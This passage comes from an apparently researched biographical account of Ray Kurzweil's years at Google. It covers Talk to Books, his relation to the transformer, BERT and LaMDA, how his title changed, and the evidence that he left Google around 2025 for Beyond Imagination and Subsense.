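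A program like this can handle the question about Kurzweil's scanning company, which the word-matcher of 2012 could not. "Bought" and "acquired" occur in similar conversations, so a sentence about Xerox acquiring the firm can score well without repeating the question's words. The program cannot check whether the sentence is true. Kurzweil and Bernstein also warned that a good match might be out of context, since the program considered each sentence alone, and that a famous book had no advantage over an obscure one. Kurzweil did not intend it to replace keyword search, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google’s new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* (2018). Google later closed the program, and Google Research's *Semantic Experiences* now describes it in the past tense.

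Talk to Books was a precursor of large language models only in a loose sense, though a publisher's 2026 biography of Kurzweil calls it one. Both learn from huge amounts of text, represent meaning as lists of numbers, and accept questions in plain English. But a large language model writes new text by predicting one word after another, while Talk to Books only returned sentences from published books. In this respect the first Smart Reply, which used a network that wrote replies word by word, was closer to a language model than the system Kurzweil's team replaced it with. Talk to Books is better described as a forerunner of semantic search, including the programs that now fetch passages for a language model to use when it answers.

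### The transformer, BERT and LaMDA

Large language models developed mainly from the work of other groups at Google. In June 2017, a month after the new Smart Reply reached Gmail, eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain and Google Research, published the transformer, a neural network in which every word's representation draws on all the other words in the passage, with weights that the network learns. In "she put the money in the bank", the word "money" can shift the representation of "bank" away from rivers. Adding up n-grams cannot do this, because each n-gram is represented by the same numbers in every sentence. The transformer takes more computation to run, but it improves greatly with more data and computing power, and it became the basis of nearly all large language models.

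Four researchers in Google's language group followed with BERT in October 2018. They hid some of the words in a large body of text and trained a transformer to fill them in from the words on both sides. Other engineers could then adapt the model to a particular task with fairly little extra training. A year later Google began using BERT in its search engine and said it would improve results for about one in ten English-language queries in the United States. People outside Kurzweil's team had made the largest advance of those years in language understanding for search, Google's most important product.

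His team soon used their work in the Universal Sentence Encoder. One of its two versions was a transformer, and the other was a simpler, faster network that averaged embeddings. Some of his colleagues also began working on programs that write. Google Research's *Smart Compose*, about a Gmail feature that finishes the user's sentences, credits Strope and two of his co-authors on the 2017 Smart Reply paper, along with many people from elsewhere in the company, but does not name Kurzweil.

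Kurzweil is listed as an author on the January 2022 paper that introduced LaMDA, a transformer that Google trained to hold open-ended conversations. It had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and later powered the first version of Google's chatbot Bard. Kurzweil's name is near the end of a list of about sixty authors, directly after Aaron Cohen and Rachel Bernstein, who had both worked on Talk to Books. Lifeboat's statement that his team contributed to LaMDA is therefore credible. The list does not show how much the team contributed or what Kurzweil did himself, and being one of so many authors is weak evidence that he had a leading part.

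## The change of title and the end of the job, 2022 to 2026

### Dating the new title

Google does not appear to have announced when Kurzweil stopped being a director of engineering and became Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. The best evidence is the short biographies published with his interviews, talks and books. Organizers and publishers copy these from one another and rarely update them. An early use of the new title therefore shows that he already held it, but a late use of the old title is only weak evidence that he had not yet changed posts.

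Li introduced Kurzweil as a director of engineering in an undated *Conversations with Maya* interview, probably the last to use the old title while it was still correct. Kurzweil talks about going through "a terrible time with the pandemic" and hopes that science will end it, which suggests the interview took place in 2020 or early 2021.

The new title first appears on Kurzweil's own site, in The Kurzweil Library's *meet Ray Kurzweil* (2023), which is dated 1 January 2023. That date may only mean some time in 2023, since an archive of his press coverage gives the date 1 January 2024 for la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), an interview the Italian newspaper published in December 2024. The biography is unlikely to be much later than its date, because its list of his books omits *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which came out in June 2024. The earliest use by someone unconnected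 with Kurzweil seems to be a blog post of 12 December 2023, in which Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about AI, called him "lead Researcher and AI Visionary at Google".

Kurzweil's title therefore changed between about 2020 and the end of 2023, or before 2023 if the date on his site is exact. The new title was standard by 2024, when EmTech MIT, a technology conference, listed it. That October, his friend Peter Diamandis asked him on a podcast for his current title at Google, and he answered "Principal Research AI Visionary", a slight variation on the new title.

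Some pages still used the old title years after it had changed. In December 2024, Gradient's *Dr. Ray Kurzweil*, a page from an investment fund that Google had started, still gave that title and stated that he was heading a team. Closer To Truth's *Raymond Kurzweil*, a page from a television series about science and philosophy, still gave it in July 2026. La Repubblica wrote that he "served as a director of engineering at Google", which sounds as if he had left the company. He had left only that post, since two months earlier he had told Diamandis his current title.

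### From manager to adviser

The only explanation of the change seems to be Kurzweil's own. In *At 76, Ray Kurzweil, the man who wants to live forever*, an interview for Wired, Levy (2024) asked what he had been doing at Google, which had "always been a bit mysterious". Kurzweil said that he had started a group called Descartes and ended up supervising around 40 people, which "involved a lot of bureaucracy". His boss told him that he would really like to come up with ideas. Kurzweil said he was now advising on AI and giving his ideas to "the CEO and other people". He did not name the boss or say when they spoke.

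This fits the wording of the two titles. Large technology companies usually have one career ladder for managers and another for senior specialists, who can reach a similar rank without running a team. "Director" is normally a management title and "principal" a specialist one, often of about the same rank. If Google followed this practice, Kurzweil stopped managing staff but kept his rank. This is an inference, because Google has not published his grade. "AI Visionary" does not sound like a grade and was probably devised for him.

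Kurzweil's version is plausible, since he had written books throughout his career and plenty of people who like inventing things dislike performance reviews. But a boss who wanted to take a team away from a manager in his seventies might have said much the same thing, and by then other groups' work on the transformer had overtaken the methods behind Smart Reply. It is hard to choose between these explanations without an account from the boss.

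It is also unclear whether the title and the team changed together. According to the 2023 biography, "he + his team of software programmers" were still studying how computers could understand language. Either he took the new title first and gave up the team later, or whoever updated the page changed the title and left an old sentence in place. By the following year, neither the team nor the language work appeared in *Meet Ray Kurzweil*, the biography on the website for his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Written before the book's release in June 2024, it describes him as "looking at the long-term implications of technology and society". This role is very different from the one he had agreed with Page, which was to bring natural-language understanding to Google, and failure in it is harder to define.

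How much his advice mattered is unknown. He told Levy that people took his views more seriously because things he had predicted had come true, but he gave no example of a decision he had influenced. TIME, which put him on its 2024 list of influential people in AI, wrote that he "still devotes his days to pondering the technology". Levy met him at a public library near Kurzweil's home in Newton, Massachusetts, so Kurzweil was living near Boston again, at least part of the time.

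The new job overlapped a great deal with his work as an author, though the two sometimes had to be kept separate. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI scientist Ray Kurzweil*, which reposts the introduction to a 2024 Observer interview, calls the Google post his "day job" but adds that he spoke to the newspaper in a personal capacity. He took a noticeably softer position than Google when Levy asked about Blake Lemoine, an engineer who says he worked in Kurzweil's lab. Google dismissed Lemoine in 2022 after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was conscious, a claim the company rejected. Kurzweil said, "I've never called him wrong." He thought that one could consider language models conscious, although in his view they were "not quite there yet".

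### How far to trust Kurzweil's recollections

Much of this account depends on what Kurzweil remembered in 2024. His figure of 40 people is close to the 35 in an earlier biography. He was less exact about Talk to Books, which he told Levy had processed 200,000 books, about twice the figure in his 2018 announcement.

Kurzweil also added to the story of his hiring, saying in both the Levy interview and the podcast that he had started his company two weeks before Page offered to buy it. Diamandis, who had joined the company's board, recalled on the podcast that it was called Patterns, that they had hoped to raise about $50 million, and that he had introduced Kurzweil to Page and gone with him to the meeting. When Kurzweil objected that the company had not really done anything yet, Page asked whether it was worth anything. Kurzweil replied that he would not have asked for an investment if it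 weren't, and Page said he would buy it.

This supports the view that Kurzweil came to Page for capital. It also makes the hire look partly like the purchase of a very young company, which the December 2012 announcement did not mention. Diamandis is a second witness, but a friendly one, and he and Kurzweil were prompting each other about a conversation from twelve years earlier. The account Kurzweil gave Levy also starts differently, with Bill Gates, who had read *How to Create a Mind* and wanted to build such a mind in a computer. Kurzweil seems reliable about the outline of events and less so about the details. The same is probably true of his account of the later change of job. He did stop managing and start advising, but he may not have quoted his boss exactly.

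### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023 Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. This was the largest reorganization of AI research at the company during Kurzweil's time there, but there is no good evidence that it moved him into the new unit or cost him his team. His group was not part of Brain, so the merger need not have moved him. His biographies from the next two years list his employer simply as Google.

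His remark about advising "the CEO" is weak evidence of a connection to Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has its own chief executive, but someone who works for Google and mentions the CEO most likely means Sundar Pichai, who runs the whole company. The dates also count slightly against a connection, since the new title appears on a page dated three months before the merger. Some members of his old team may have joined Google DeepMind, but that would not show that he did.

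### Whether he left in 2025

Kurzweil was at Google in October 2024, when he told Diamandis his title. The Kurzweil Library (2025) calls him "currently an executive at Google" on a page dated 1 February 2025. This is weaker evidence, because the same sentence had been online since at least May 2024 and the site may have updated the date without checking the text.

In October 2025 he went to MIT to accept an alumni award, and the university described his position in two ways. MIT's page on the award describes him, in the present tense, as a Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reported that he had recently become chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics company he had co-founded, and that he "has also held a position at Google in recent years". That wording could mean that he had just left Google or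 that he still worked there. The new appointment does not show that he had left, since he had been involved with the robotics company for years while working for Google.

Two biographies from 2026 describe the job as over. BenBella, the publisher of his forthcoming memoir, writes that he "served as" director of engineering and later principal researcher and AI visionary "for 13 years". This sentence covers both titles, so unlike la Repubblica's, it cannot refer only to his first post. Simon & Schuster, which distributes the memoir for BenBella, uses the same text and so adds no independent support. Of these sources, only Speakers Associates, an agency that takes bookings for his talks, gives the year the job ended, with the dates "2012 to 2025". It also credits him with leading work on language for the whole thirteen years, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Levy, so its biography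 is not reliable on every point.

The figure of thirteen years does not narrow down when Kurzweil left. Thirteen full years from his first day would have ended in December 2025, and if he stayed until then, even MIT's use of the present tense in October was correct. But authors and agents round such figures, and subtracting 2012 from 2025 gives thirteen whatever the month.

The main evidence that Kurzweil was still at Google came in September 2026, when the brain-interface company Subsense (2026) announced that he was joining it as an adviser. Its press release called him "a principal researcher and AI visionary at Google" and quoted him, so he or someone working for him may well have seen the text. A Fortune article published the same day, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), called him a "Google researcher" and put "AI visionary" in quotation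 marks. The wording is so close to the press release that it probably comes from it, in which case the article is not separate evidence. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) described him as a futurist and researcher who advised Subsense, with no mention of Google.

A biography is more likely to be wrong in saying that Kurzweil still works at Google than in saying that he has left. A company that needs a line about a famous adviser can easily copy one from 2024. In September 2026, the author page at Penguin Random House, which sells *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still had "is a Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google". The past tense and the total of thirteen years could not have been copied from an old biography, so someone must have written them deliberately, and authors usually supply or at least approve the biographies that their publishers print.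 HumanX, a conference where he spoke in April 2026, also left Google out and billed him as "Inventor, Author, Futurist".

Kurzweil's employment therefore very likely ended in 2025, probably in the second half. Coverage of his later roles includes no statement from him or Google about his departure. It is not known whether he resigned, retired or lost the post, or whether he still advises the company informally.

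### After Google

His main post is now at Beyond Imagination, which develops humanoid robots for industrial work. He co-founded it in 2018 and became its chief AI officer in 2025. That May, Chmielewski and Tong reported for Reuters that Gauntlet Ventures alone would back a $100 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million.

Subsense's work is closer to Kurzweil's forecast that tiny robots in the brain will connect people to computers. The company wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and steer them with magnetic coils in a cap, so that they can stimulate neurons or read their activity. According to Oreskovic, Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was only a mock-up. Kurzweil advises on what the technology might become after its first medical uses and leaves the present engineering to other people,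 much as he did in his last post at Google.
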